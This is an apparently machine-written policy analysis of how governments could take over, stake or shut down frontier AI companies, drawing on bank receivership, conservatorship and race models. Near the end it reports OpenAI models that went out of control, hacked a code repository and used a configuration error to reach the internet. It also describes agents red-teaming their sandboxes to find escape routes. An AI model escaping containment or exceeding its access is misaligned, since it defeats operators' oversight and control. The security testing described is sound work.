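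About 3,500 banks have failed since 1933, and in 71% of cases another bank took over the business. Regulators can also act before a bank runs out of money, for example if it hides its records or wilfully disobeys an order. But the weekend procedure depends on deposit insurance, because customers who trust the guarantee leave their money in the bank, and an AI company's customers would have no such reason to stay.

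The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended this approach to large financial companies other than insured banks, including the parent companies of banks. Using this power, known as Title II or orderly liquidation authority, requires the agreement of two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. They must consider whether the company is close to default, whether ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and whether a private rescue is available. If the company's board objects, the Treasury Secretary applies to a federal court under seal, and the court has 24 hours to decide. The FDIC then takes over the parent company and keeps its subsidiaries running under a bridge company. Most of the losses fall on the parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors.

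Britain has special administration for water companies, energy suppliers and railways, among others. A court appoints an administrator, as in an ordinary insolvency, but the administrator's main duty is to keep the service running. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, administrators ran it with government money for about 13 months and then sold it to a competitor, Octopus. The law on water companies goes further by letting ministers, or the regulator with their consent, ask for special administration when a company has seriously breached its main duties, even if it can pay its debts. This is a useful model for AI, but it is untested, because no water company had entered special administration by the end of 2025.

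### Why regulators left Title II unused in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion in assets when it announced on Wednesday, 8 March 2023, that it needed to raise money to cover its losses. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on Friday. The FDIC became receiver and set up a bridge bank, so ordinary bank receivership did work. But officials did not use Title II or follow the bank's 2022 resolution plan, in which it had called its own failure an "unlikely event". By Sunday they had guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and the Federal Reserve had offered emergency loans to the whole banking system. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion.

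Zhang gives two reasons. Title II deals with one company at a time, so it cannot calm a panic that has spread to others. Runs were also starting at similar banks, so officials could not tell whether the trouble was confined to one company, and they feared that a mistake with an untested tool could cause a financial crisis. Rich and well-connected depositors pressed them to do something familiar. David Sacks, later Trump's AI czar, publicly demanded that they protect all depositors before Monday. Swiss officials also avoided using their emergency plans for Credit Suisse that month, although their regulator had called the plans ready to implement. When the bank got into trouble, they arranged a publicly supported takeover by its rival UBS.

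The banking scholar Arthur Wilmarth suggests a different motive. He thinks officials probably wanted to avoid borrowing from the Treasury during a political fight over the federal debt ceiling. The FDIC would have had to borrow because the fund that pays for a Title II receivership is empty, since bank lobbyists defeated a proposal to make banks pay into it in advance. Wilmarth also points out that Title II excludes insured banks, so only Silicon Valley Bank's parent company could have entered it.

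This exclusion makes 2023 a weaker test than Zhang suggests. The run was by the bank's depositors, and putting its parent company into Title II would not by itself have protected them. Still, fear and lack of money could stop officials from using a new power over AI companies. Zhang proposes extending Title II to somewhat smaller companies, so that regulators can practise when less is at stake. For AI, that would mean using the power on a smaller developer before anyone needs it for OpenAI, and collecting the money in advance.

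### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, had bought risky oil and gas loans, and deposit insurance covered only 15% of its deposits. Rumours that it might fail began on 7 May 1984, and within ten days it had lost about 30% of its funding. The FDIC and other banks provided $2 billion in capital, and a group of 24 banks offered more than $5.3 billion in funding. The FDIC also promised to protect every depositor and creditor in full.

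This solved the problem only briefly. In July the FDIC agreed to take over billions of dollars of bad loans and put $1 billion of capital into the parent company, in exchange for preferred shares convertible into about 80% of the ordinary shares. It also installed new leaders. The FDIC finished selling its shares in 1991, and the rescue cost it about $1.1 billion.

The FDIC therefore changed Continental's management and took most of the ownership without closing the bank or putting it into receivership. Zhang calls the case a success for intervention in a single company and a forerunner of Title II. But Continental's creditors lost nothing, while Title II is supposed to make creditors bear losses, so the case is better evidence for a rescue in exchange for a large public stake than for receivership.

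### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of American mortgages when house prices collapsed. On 6 September 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, their regulator, put both into conservatorship with the consent of their boards, who had little choice. The agency took over the powers of the directors, managers and shareholders, and replaced both chief executives.

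The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, a limit it later raised. In return it received $1 billion of preferred shares in each, which rank ahead of ordinary shares for dividends, and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. The usual explanation for 79.9% is that a stake of 80% might have forced the government to count the companies' debts as its own. The two companies eventually drew about $191 billion, and the preferred shares grew by the same amount.

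At first the Treasury collected a 10% dividend. In August 2012 it and the conservator changed the terms so that almost all of the companies' profits went to the Treasury. By 2019 the companies had paid the Treasury about $301 billion, about $110 billion more than they had drawn. None of this reduced what they owed, because the payments counted as dividends, not repayments. Since then the companies have kept their profits to build capital, but the Treasury's claim has grown with those profits and stood at about $340 billion at the end of 2024.

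Shareholders sued over the 2012 change. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the conservator had acted within its powers, because the statute let it put the public's interests ahead of the shareholders'. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million on a separate claim that the change had broken an implied term of their contract.

Both companies were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025, more than 17 years after officials had presented it as temporary. The Trump administration was then discussing selling shares to the public. The Treasury had not used its warrants, which expire in September 2028.

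The rescue achieved its immediate purpose of keeping mortgages available during the crisis. But the government also gained control of the companies and a claim on nearly all their profits, so it had little financial reason to release them. If a government takes shares in an AI company when it appoints a receiver, it should fix the size of its claim at the start and let repayments reduce it.

### Whether the law covers a solvent AI company

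None of these special regimes fits a profitable AI developer that has become dangerous. Bank law covers banks, Title II covers companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from finance, and the British regimes cover named industries. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, leaving it subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes.

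Some of those statutes are powerful. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models for a time, but export controls restrict who may receive a model and don't give the government control of the company. The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to fill defence orders first and allocate materials. Another law lets him take possession of a plant if its owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but not because the plant endangers the public. If he seized a company without a statute authorising it, his legal position would be weak, because the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952.

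Going to court may be more promising. If a developer broke the law and then defied a judge's orders, the judge could appoint a receiver to carry them out, although courts treat this as a last resort. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers, and the court can appoint a receiver to wind it up. That would be an extraordinary step against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would close the company rather than make it safer.

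All of these routes require something besides danger, such as a broken law, a defied order or a refused military contract. A government that wants to replace a solvent AI company's managers because its models are unsafe should therefore ask for a new statute.

### Proposals that come close

The bill with the most immediate purpose, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would allow models to be shut down but leave the company's managers in place. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. OpenAI had just admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models,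 and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very large model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

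News reports disagree about the penalty for defiance. Tom's Hardware gives a maximum of $20 million a day, and Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives $20 million per violation. A company that held out for ten days might owe $200 million or only $20 million. Even the daily fine might not force a company to comply. Anthropic's revenue in May was running at nearly $130 million a day, so a company of that size could afford the fine and keep its model running. A receiver could carry out the order the managers had refused.

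In August 2026, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Like the Sanders bill, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the government act before anyone is hurt. Named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, and could recall a model already in service. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. This is a better design for court review than a fine,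 because the government has to justify itself within three days. But it assumes that the company's managers will carry out the order.

Plans for failed AI companies go much further, and New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* comes closest to a full receivership plan. A council of regulators would designate AI companies whose failure would disrupt hospitals, banks or government agencies. If a designated company was failing or likely to fail, a new body called FDIC-Tech would take it over, remove its managers and keep its services running. FDIC-Tech could forbid anyone to delete model weights, even where a contract required deletion. The government would then take all the equity and convert the company into a non-profit research institute. A tax on advanced chips and large training runs would cover the cost, along with premiums from the designated companies.

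The AI half of New Consensus's plan is plainly nationalization, because the state would never give the company back. New Consensus denies that the banking half is nationalization, because the shareholders of a failed bank have already lost everything. But the AI half would start with companies that were only "likely to fail", whose shares might still be worth something. The plan would value a company's equipment at liquidation prices, add the value of software that had already earned revenue, subtract debts and exclude future growth. A company with $10 billion of equipment, $15 billion of proven software and $5 billion of debt would be valued at $20 billion, even if investors had just valued it at $200 billion. Applying this formula to a solvent company would invite the constitutional claims described earlier over the taking of property.

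In *After the AI Crash*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) opposes any bailout of AI companies. He wants Congress to turn data centers left idle by a crash into a public cloud and to keep funding AI research for public purposes. If the government does give companies financial relief, he thinks the public should get something of similar value in return, such as shares. His plan would save buildings and chips, but it has no receiver to keep a failed developer's models running in the meantime.

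The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies should become permanent public agencies if investors abandon them. Bodies like the national laboratories would take over research and product development, while local or regional utilities would run the computing. Schneier and Sanders think neither company can last as a private firm, but concede that the timeline is unclear.

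| Proposal | Covers a solvent company? | Replaces the managers? | How public control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | The order ends |
| ARI | Yes | No | After 72 hours, or when a court refuses to extend the order |
| New Consensus | Only if it is likely to fail | Yes | It doesn't; the company becomes a public institution |
| Ramzanali | No | No receiver | It doesn't; the data centers become a public cloud |
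| Schneier and Sanders | No | Yes | It doesn't; the companies become public agencies |

The two proposals that cover healthy companies leave the managers in charge. The two that replace managers apply to companies in financial trouble, and neither provides for returning the company afterward.

### A takeover from start to finish

The sequence below is a design that combines elements from banking, utilities and other sectors with parts of the AI proposals. It assumes Congress has passed a statute authorizing it. No government has tried it on an AI company.

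| Step | When | Who acts | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company defies a shutdown order, hides a serious incident or cannot pay for another 30 days of operation | The government's AI testing agency | Bank law and British water law |
| Application | A Friday evening, under seal | Two agencies together | Title II |
| Appointment | Within 24 hours | A federal judge | Court-appointed receivers |
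| Custody of weights | The first few hours | The receiver's technical team | New Consensus |
| Cloud contracts, payroll and customers | The first weekend | The receiver | Bridge banks |
| Safety decisions | From the first day | The agency sets limits and the receiver applies them | Nursing-home receivers |
| Court review | Within 72 hours, then every 90 days | The judge, with the company present | ARI |
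| Return or sale | Within six months, with one possible extension | The receiver, with the judge's approval | Bank sales |

**Trigger.** If a model is dangerous, the agency should normally order the company to restrict it, because the company's own engineers can do this faster than an outside receiver. Receivership should follow only if the company refuses, conceals what happened or cannot regain control. If a company is in financial trouble, the agency should first ask whether private investors will rescue it. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted meetings at which 14 firms agreed to put $3.625 billion into the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in exchange for a 90% stake. The Federal Reserve lent nothing. An AI company's chip and cloud suppliers might likewise rescue it if it owes them money.

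**Application.** Requiring two agencies to apply for receivership would make it harder for one official to use it as a threat in some other dispute. The application has to be secret, because warning would give a hostile employee time to copy or delete the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 27 minutes.

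**Appointment.** The judge should choose the receiver from a list of people whom officials have vetted for security and conflicts of interest. An insolvency specialist can manage contracts and creditors but needs a technical deputy who has run large AI systems. The order should state what the receiver may not do, which might include changing a model's political content or giving customers' conversations to government agencies without the warrant those agencies would otherwise need.

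The technical team would secure the model weights by changing the passwords and encryption keys, blocking deletions, and requiring two people to approve any copy. It would also need a list of every place where the weights are stored, which may include other companies' systems. Microsoft, for example, obtained rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 under an agreement the two companies announced in October 2025. A receiver at OpenAI would not automatically control any copies Microsoft held, so the court order would have to cover partners as well.

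**Cloud contracts.** Most of the models would stop within hours if the cloud companies cut off the computers they run on. Bankruptcy law generally stops suppliers from cancelling a contract just because a customer has filed for bankruptcy, but a receivership for safety reasons has no such automatic protection. The statute should provide it and guarantee that suppliers are paid for what the receiver uses. A company that spends $40 billion a year more than it earns needs about $110 million a day, or nearly $10 billion over 90 days. The receiver could cut this sharply by pausing the training of new models, but would still have to pay for long-term computing contracts. The government should collect this money before a crisis, perhaps through the premiums that New Consensus proposes, so that the receiver doesn't start with an empty fund, as it would under Title II.

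After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC offered the bank's employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary. A receiver at an AI company could afford to be at least as generous. If 5,000 employees earn an average of $400,000 a year in cash, payroll is about $5.5 million a day, so doubling it would add only 5% to a daily shortfall of $110 million. But much of the employees' wealth would be in shares. A receivership for safety reasons should leave those shares with their owners, which would give employees a reason to help the company recover.

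The receiver should announce on the first day that existing customer contracts continue, and tell hospitals, utilities and public agencies whom to call. If the newest model is unsafe, the receiver can move customers to an older one. Some customers' software will work badly with the older model, so AI companies should test this switch every year, before any receivership.

**Safety decisions.** A receiver who wants to repay creditors has a reason to release a profitable model too soon. The statute should therefore put public safety first, continuity of essential services second, and the financial interests of creditors and owners third. The testing agency would decide whether a model was safe enough to run. The receiver would carry out that decision with the mildest measure that works, which might be limiting how many requests the model answers, disconnecting it from the internet, or shutting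 it down. The same rules must apply to models that only employees use, because the receiver would otherwise be running systems that nobody outside the company had checked.

**Court review.** The company should get a hearing within 72 hours, with lawyers it chooses and pays from its own funds. The government would have to show substantial evidence that the trigger was met, and specially cleared lawyers could see any secret evidence. The judge should review the receivership every 90 days and end it if the reason for it no longer exists. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had only 30 days to challenge the appointment of their conservator, and that deadline did not limit how long the conservatorship lasted.

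**Return or sale.** The judge should write the conditions for return at the start. The company might have to pass an outside audit, replace the executives who hid an incident and show that it can shut its models down. Once it meets the conditions, a solvent company goes back to its shareholders. If the company cannot pay its debts, the receiver sells it, and any foreign buyer automatically faces a security review. The highest bidder may well be a competitor. New Consensus objects that selling to competitors makes large companies larger, as happened when JPMorgan Chase, already the biggest American bank, bought most of First Republic Bank in 2023. The receiver could reduce the problem by selling the models, products and computing capacity separately, but the research team may not be worth much without the computing capacity.

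### How a receivership could fail

Researchers might leave a company placed in receivership. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and he returned within five days. This is the best evidence of what happens when someone removes the head of a frontier AI company against the staff's wishes, though the employees also had job offers from Microsoft and were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so a receiver could not make researchers stay.

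*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier laboratory, describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces Anthropic to change a model. A few senior researchers resign, others stop working late, and managers have to reorganize their teams. Investors become nervous, customers leave, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind. The scenario assumes that things get worse at each step, but it illustrates a real weakness in any plan to take over a company for its abilities, because much of what makes the company valuable is knowledge that nobody has written down.

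The proposals for failed companies take opposite approaches to keeping staff. New Consensus would link pay to private salaries but cap it at a multiple of the median worker's pay. It would also forbid mass layoffs, a ban that would not prevent resignations. Schneier and Sanders would match pay to the civil service and let anyone who objects leave. Their approach would be reasonable for a public laboratory with modest aims but disastrous for one meant to stay at the frontier. If a receivership is meant only to contain a dangerous model, the company can lose many researchers but must keep the engineers who know how to shut the systems down, so the receiver should offer those engineers the largest bonuses.

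Customers could leave even faster than staff. Many businesses already buy models from several developers and can move some of their work within days. If a company with $47 billion in annual revenue lost 30% of it, as Continental lost 30% of its funding, its shortfall would grow by almost $39 million a day. A government guarantee that services will continue for a year might persuade hospitals and ministries to stay. Customers who left because they thought the model was dangerous would be harder to persuade, and the receiver shouldn't try before the agency has tested the model.

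Some of the company's assets will be abroad, where an American court order has no automatic effect. Google DeepMind's main laboratory is in London, and American developers use data centers in several countries. Foreign courts often cooperate with American bankruptcies under established procedures, but those procedures may not cover a solvent company that the government has taken over for safety reasons. Timing also matters, as it did in June 1974, when German regulators closed Herstatt, a small bank that traded currencies, during the working day. Banks that had already paid Herstatt were still waiting for dollars in New York, and payments stalled around the world. A receiver who changed the passwords in San Francisco while the London office was still working normally could cause similar confusion, or leave copies of the weights exposed. The government should agree beforehand with the countries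 that host the largest sites on who will secure them and when.

The receiver may also not understand the company. The first AI receiver would have no past cases to learn from, whereas bank receivers have thousands, and would depend on employees who might be loyal to the old managers. Regular exercises at smaller developers would help, as would a continuity plan that lists where the weights are, who holds the keys and which contracts keep the models running. Large banks already write such plans, and a government study found that companies spent between $500,000 and $105 million a year on them. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that a plan is of little use if officials have never practised it.

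Control meant to be temporary might never end. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the standard examples. Another is medical care in California's prisons, which a federal judge placed under a receiver in 2006 because poor care was killing inmates. That receivership was still in place at the end of 2025. The delay had little to do with money. The state had to show that it could provide decent care by itself, and handing prisons back one at a time took many years.

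An AI receivership could persist for similar reasons, since every new model brings new dangers and no official wants to return a company shortly before something goes wrong. The statute should therefore end the receivership within a year unless Congress votes to extend it. The government should recover its costs but take no profits. The deadline could return a company to the people who made it dangerous. The judge can reduce this risk by barring particular executives and keeping an outside monitor in place after the receiver leaves. The agency would also keep its power to order a shutdown.

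## How each instrument would affect the pace of AI development

The pace of AI development can mean how fast one company trains better models, how soon it releases them, or how fast the whole industry moves. A government can delay a release without delaying the research behind the next model, and it can stop one company while its competitors carry on.

### How a public stake pushes in both directions

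A public stake can speed up AI development by making it cheaper for a company to raise money, but the savings may be small. The borrowing studies imply that a developer might save $360 million a year on $50 billion of risky debt, which would cover about 0.9% of a $40 billion annual shortfall. A stake would therefore affect the pace of development mainly if it kept investors from abandoning a company that would otherwise have to stop training new models.

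A government may also protect a company it partly owns from new rules or foreign restrictions. AI companies already have some of this protection without a public shareholder. Mint's *The high political cost of Trump’s loyalty to Jensen Huang* describes Trump as staking his second-term legacy on the idea that whatever is good for AI companies is good for America. But the protection may not last. Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that they will definitely look into the government's equity stakes in 2027. A company that gave the administration shares in return for goodwill could have to defend the deal before a hostile committee.

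Favouritism in government contracts would slow the developers that the state doesn't own, by leaving them less revenue to spend on training.

Vetoes can slow the company itself, but only on the decisions they list and if the holder chooses to use them. The draft term sheet's veto over dangerous releases could delay a model for weeks without affecting the company's research. Stakes in several competitors could have a broader effect, because a company has less reason to beat a rival that has the same shareholder.

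### The common-ownership model

Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold large stakes in competing companies. In the standard model, the managers of company A maximize A's own profit plus λ times the profit of its rival, B. If λ is 0, they ignore B's profit. If λ is 1, they care about B's profit as much as A's, as if the two companies had merged. Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*, give the formula, here in slightly different notation:

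λ = Σ γ<sub>A</sub>β<sub>B</sub> / Σ γ<sub>A</sub>β<sub>A</sub>

For each shareholder, γ<sub>A</sub> is the control weight, meaning their influence over A's decisions, and β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> are the fractions of each company's profit that they receive. The numerator multiplies each shareholder's influence over A by their share of B's profit and sums the results. The denominator does the same with A's profit.

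The table applies the formula to a state that holds equal stakes in A and B. The other owners of each company own nothing in its rival. Where the state has votes, every owner's influence matches its shareholding.

| State's stake in each company | Other owners of each company | Top of the formula | Bottom of the formula | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, no votes | One owner with 95% | 0 × 0.05 = 0 | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 0 |
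| 5%, with votes | One owner with 95% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905 | 0.003 |
| 5%, with votes | 95 owners with 1% each | 0.0025 | 0.0025 + 0.0095 = 0.012 | 0.21 |
| 50%, with votes | One owner with 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50%, with votes | 50 owners with 1% each | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.255 | 0.98 |

Suppose A would gain $1 billion by releasing a model a month early, and B would lose $1.5 billion as a result. With λ at 0, A releases early. With λ at 0.5, A's managers count B's loss as $750 million and still release early. With λ at 0.98, they count it as $1.47 billion and wait.

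Control rights, rather than revenue, would therefore make a race less intense. A non-voting fund would leave λ at zero whether it collected 5% or 40% of every AI developer's profits. A golden share on its own also adds nothing to λ, because its holder receives no profit from either company. The holder can delay a release with a veto, but this doesn't make managers less keen to win.

A 5% voting stake could carry influence at a company whose other shareholders are all small. But founders or a foundation already control the leading AI companies, so they resemble the table's second row more than its third. Half-ownership under the Sanders bill would fall between the last two rows.

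Two companies that share an owner may weigh each other's profits unequally. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium industry, gives an example in which one investor owns half of a refining company and all of its competitor. The half-owned company values its competitor's profit as much as its own, while the competitor values the half-owned company's profit only half as much as its own. The same imbalance would arise if a government nationalized a failed AI developer and also held half of a healthy one, and the healthy company would lose its reason to take customers from the public one.

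### The antitrust objection

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the Sanders bill would weaken competition throughout the industry. The think tank points out that the public directors at every company would have to pursue the same goals, so they would tend to vote the same way. The bill's ban on coordinating competitors seems hard to enforce, because two directors with identical instructions can reach the same decision without speaking to each other.

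Owning shares in competitors is common and usually lawful, and index funds do it by design, so American Action Forum overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. But Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law from 1914, bars the same person from serving as a director of two competitors, and the Justice Department has argued that an investor can't avoid the ban by appointing a different person to each board. Suing the public fund might also be difficult, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was not subject to antitrust liability.

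How an investor uses the shares matters more. In 2024 Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held more than 30% of each of three large coal producers. The states allege that the managers used their shares to make the producers cut output, raising prices. In August 2025 the court let the case go ahead. The federal antitrust agencies had told the court that the law protects most index investing, but not using shares in competitors to bring about industry-wide cuts in output.

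A public fund that told every AI developer to train fewer models would be doing something very similar to the coordinated output cuts that antitrust law restricts, though for safety rather than profit. Congress could exempt the fund from antitrust law, but the Sanders bill bans the coordination that would make the fund most useful for slowing a race between developers.

### The dispute over the evidence

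Research on common ownership grew rapidly with a 2018 study of American airlines by Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, which found higher fares on routes where the competing airlines had more owners in common. Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, had tested an earlier version of the study with the same data and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. The airline study's measure of common ownership included each airline's market share, which is a problem because an airline that cuts its fares wins passengers, so fares also affect the measure. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *Research on the Competitive Consequences of Common Ownership* that newer models by other economists had disproved their critics' conclusions.

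Ederer and Tecu's review reports results on both sides, but it is not a neutral source because Tecu co-wrote the airline study. In one newer airline model, common ownership had a much smaller effect than the formula predicts. Breakfast cereal prices fit better with each company maximizing its own profit, although companies may also give a small weight to rivals' profits. The λ of 0.5 for half-ownership is therefore better treated as a maximum than as a forecast.

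Prices may also be the wrong outcome to study in an AI race, where companies mainly decide what to build and whether to compete at all. One airline study found that common ownership affected which routes airlines entered, but not the fares they charged on those routes. Makers of generic drugs are less likely to enter a market when they share more owners with the company that sells the original drug.

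The closest parallel to AI developers comes from a study of pharmaceutical startups. Venture capital funds that had invested in several competing startups held back projects at the lagging ones, withheld money from those startups and redirected their research. A government that owned half of each of five AI companies might likewise tell the weakest to stop competing at the frontier. This would reduce the number of competitors but wouldn't necessarily slow the leader.

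Common ownership of AI companies could increase or reduce innovation. Ederer and Tecu describe evidence that it reduces innovation when companies sell similar products, but increases it when they use similar technology, because the shared owners gain when one company learns from another's invention. Both conditions apply to AI developers. *Characteristics Design* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for uncertainty, which is that companies with common owners can avoid taking each other's customers by making their products more different instead of producing less. One AI developer might concentrate on programming and another on medicine, with both working as fast as before.

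### When weaker rivalry makes developers more careful

Slower competition is worthwhile if companies use the time to make their AI safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of when they would. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

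A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *d* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

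*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means that a team gains as much from dropping all precautions as it would from the largest possible difference in capability.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

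Weaker rivalry therefore makes teams safer when cutting corners brings a real advantage, but it makes no difference when skill matters so much that the teams already take every precaution. With two teams and an enmity of 1, they take every precaution once μ reaches 2.

This model can be combined with the common-ownership model. If a company values its rival's success λ times as much as its own, then *e* is 1 − λ. If the state owned half of each of five companies, and each had one other owner, λ would be 0.5 and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. A 5% stake without votes would leave it at 80%. These percentages depend on invented values for capability, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than measure the danger.

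Public ownership would not reduce rivalry with foreign developers, and might increase it if each government came to treat its AI companies as national champions. If public ownership made all the American companies act as one team, and that team faced a single Chinese team with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster in the model would still be 50%.

Information can make a race more dangerous. In a model with two teams, and enmity and μ both set to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities, and it is also 67% if they know each other's. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. A government that gets test results through its shares should therefore be careful about passing them to other developers, even with good intentions.

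The model leaves out some reasons to be careful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper, suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to work well at all. Hospitals won't pay for an AI system that ignores instructions, so some precautions help a company win. The model also has a single winner, whereas real developers overtake one another repeatedly and can change their precautions between releases.

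### Stopping one company through receivership

A receiver can stop a company's training and releases on the first day, which no minority shareholder can do, but the other companies will continue. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a company that voluntarily pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with an enmity of 1, removing one of five teams lowers the chance of disaster only from 80% to 75%.

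That is still worth doing if the company is unusually reckless, since the model assumes that all the teams behave alike. A receivership could also speed up the company's rivals, who might hire its researchers, win its customers and take over its computing capacity. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If a receiver cancelled commitments on that scale to save money, the suppliers would look for other buyers, most obviously other AI developers. A receiver who wants to slow the industry should keep the capacity and leave it idle or use it for safety tests, but this would be very expensive.

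The threat of receivership would affect far more companies than receivership itself. No AI company has faced such a threat, so predictions about its effects rest on reasoning rather than evidence. Some managers would become more cautious to keep their jobs, while others might hide their mistakes.

Suppose managers who report a serious incident face a 5% chance of receivership, while those who hide one face a 30% chance that officials find out and appoint a receiver. Managers would then do better to report the incident. If reporting led to receivership 40% of the time, they would do better to hide it. The law should therefore punish concealment much more reliably than it punishes honest reports. Companies might also avoid looking for problems. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic from its software agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its importance until an audit in July. A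 company that feared receivership might have delayed the audit.

The threat could also lead companies to rush releases. If officials can block a model only before its release, a company has a reason to release it before they finish assessing it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*) that pre-release checks face heavy pressure to finish quickly. She proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a release is due. The company would then have no deadline to beat, and the assessors would also see models that only its staff use.

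### What slowed down in 2026 without public shares

| What slowed down | Who slowed it | How | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in late June | The US government | A request, with a reported warning | Training, and other companies' work |
| All use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for most of June | The US government | Export controls | Training, and other companies' work |
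| Some of OpenAI's most advanced training, for 11 days from September | OpenAI | Its own decision | Other companies' work |
| Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad, from November | The US government | Export licences | American companies' work |

The government owned no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic when it held back their models. Amazon, a large private shareholder in Anthropic, had warned officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could expose the model's hacking abilities. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to people who spoke to Axios. It then imposed export controls so strict that the company switched both models off worldwide. Tom's Hardware calls these the first American export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware.

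OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release it without approval. For about five days, the government held back both companies' newest models. A 5% stake would not have increased its power to delay them.

These interventions show that officials can quickly delay a release, but they are poor evidence that officials can slow development. Neither measure stopped the companies from training their next models, and neither applied to other developers whose models were no safer. Adam Gleave, the head of the research company FAR.AI, told Axios that people are only as safe as the least safe model on the market and that the process felt very ad hoc.

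OpenAI interrupted its own training after one of its research models used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. The company suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and the internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

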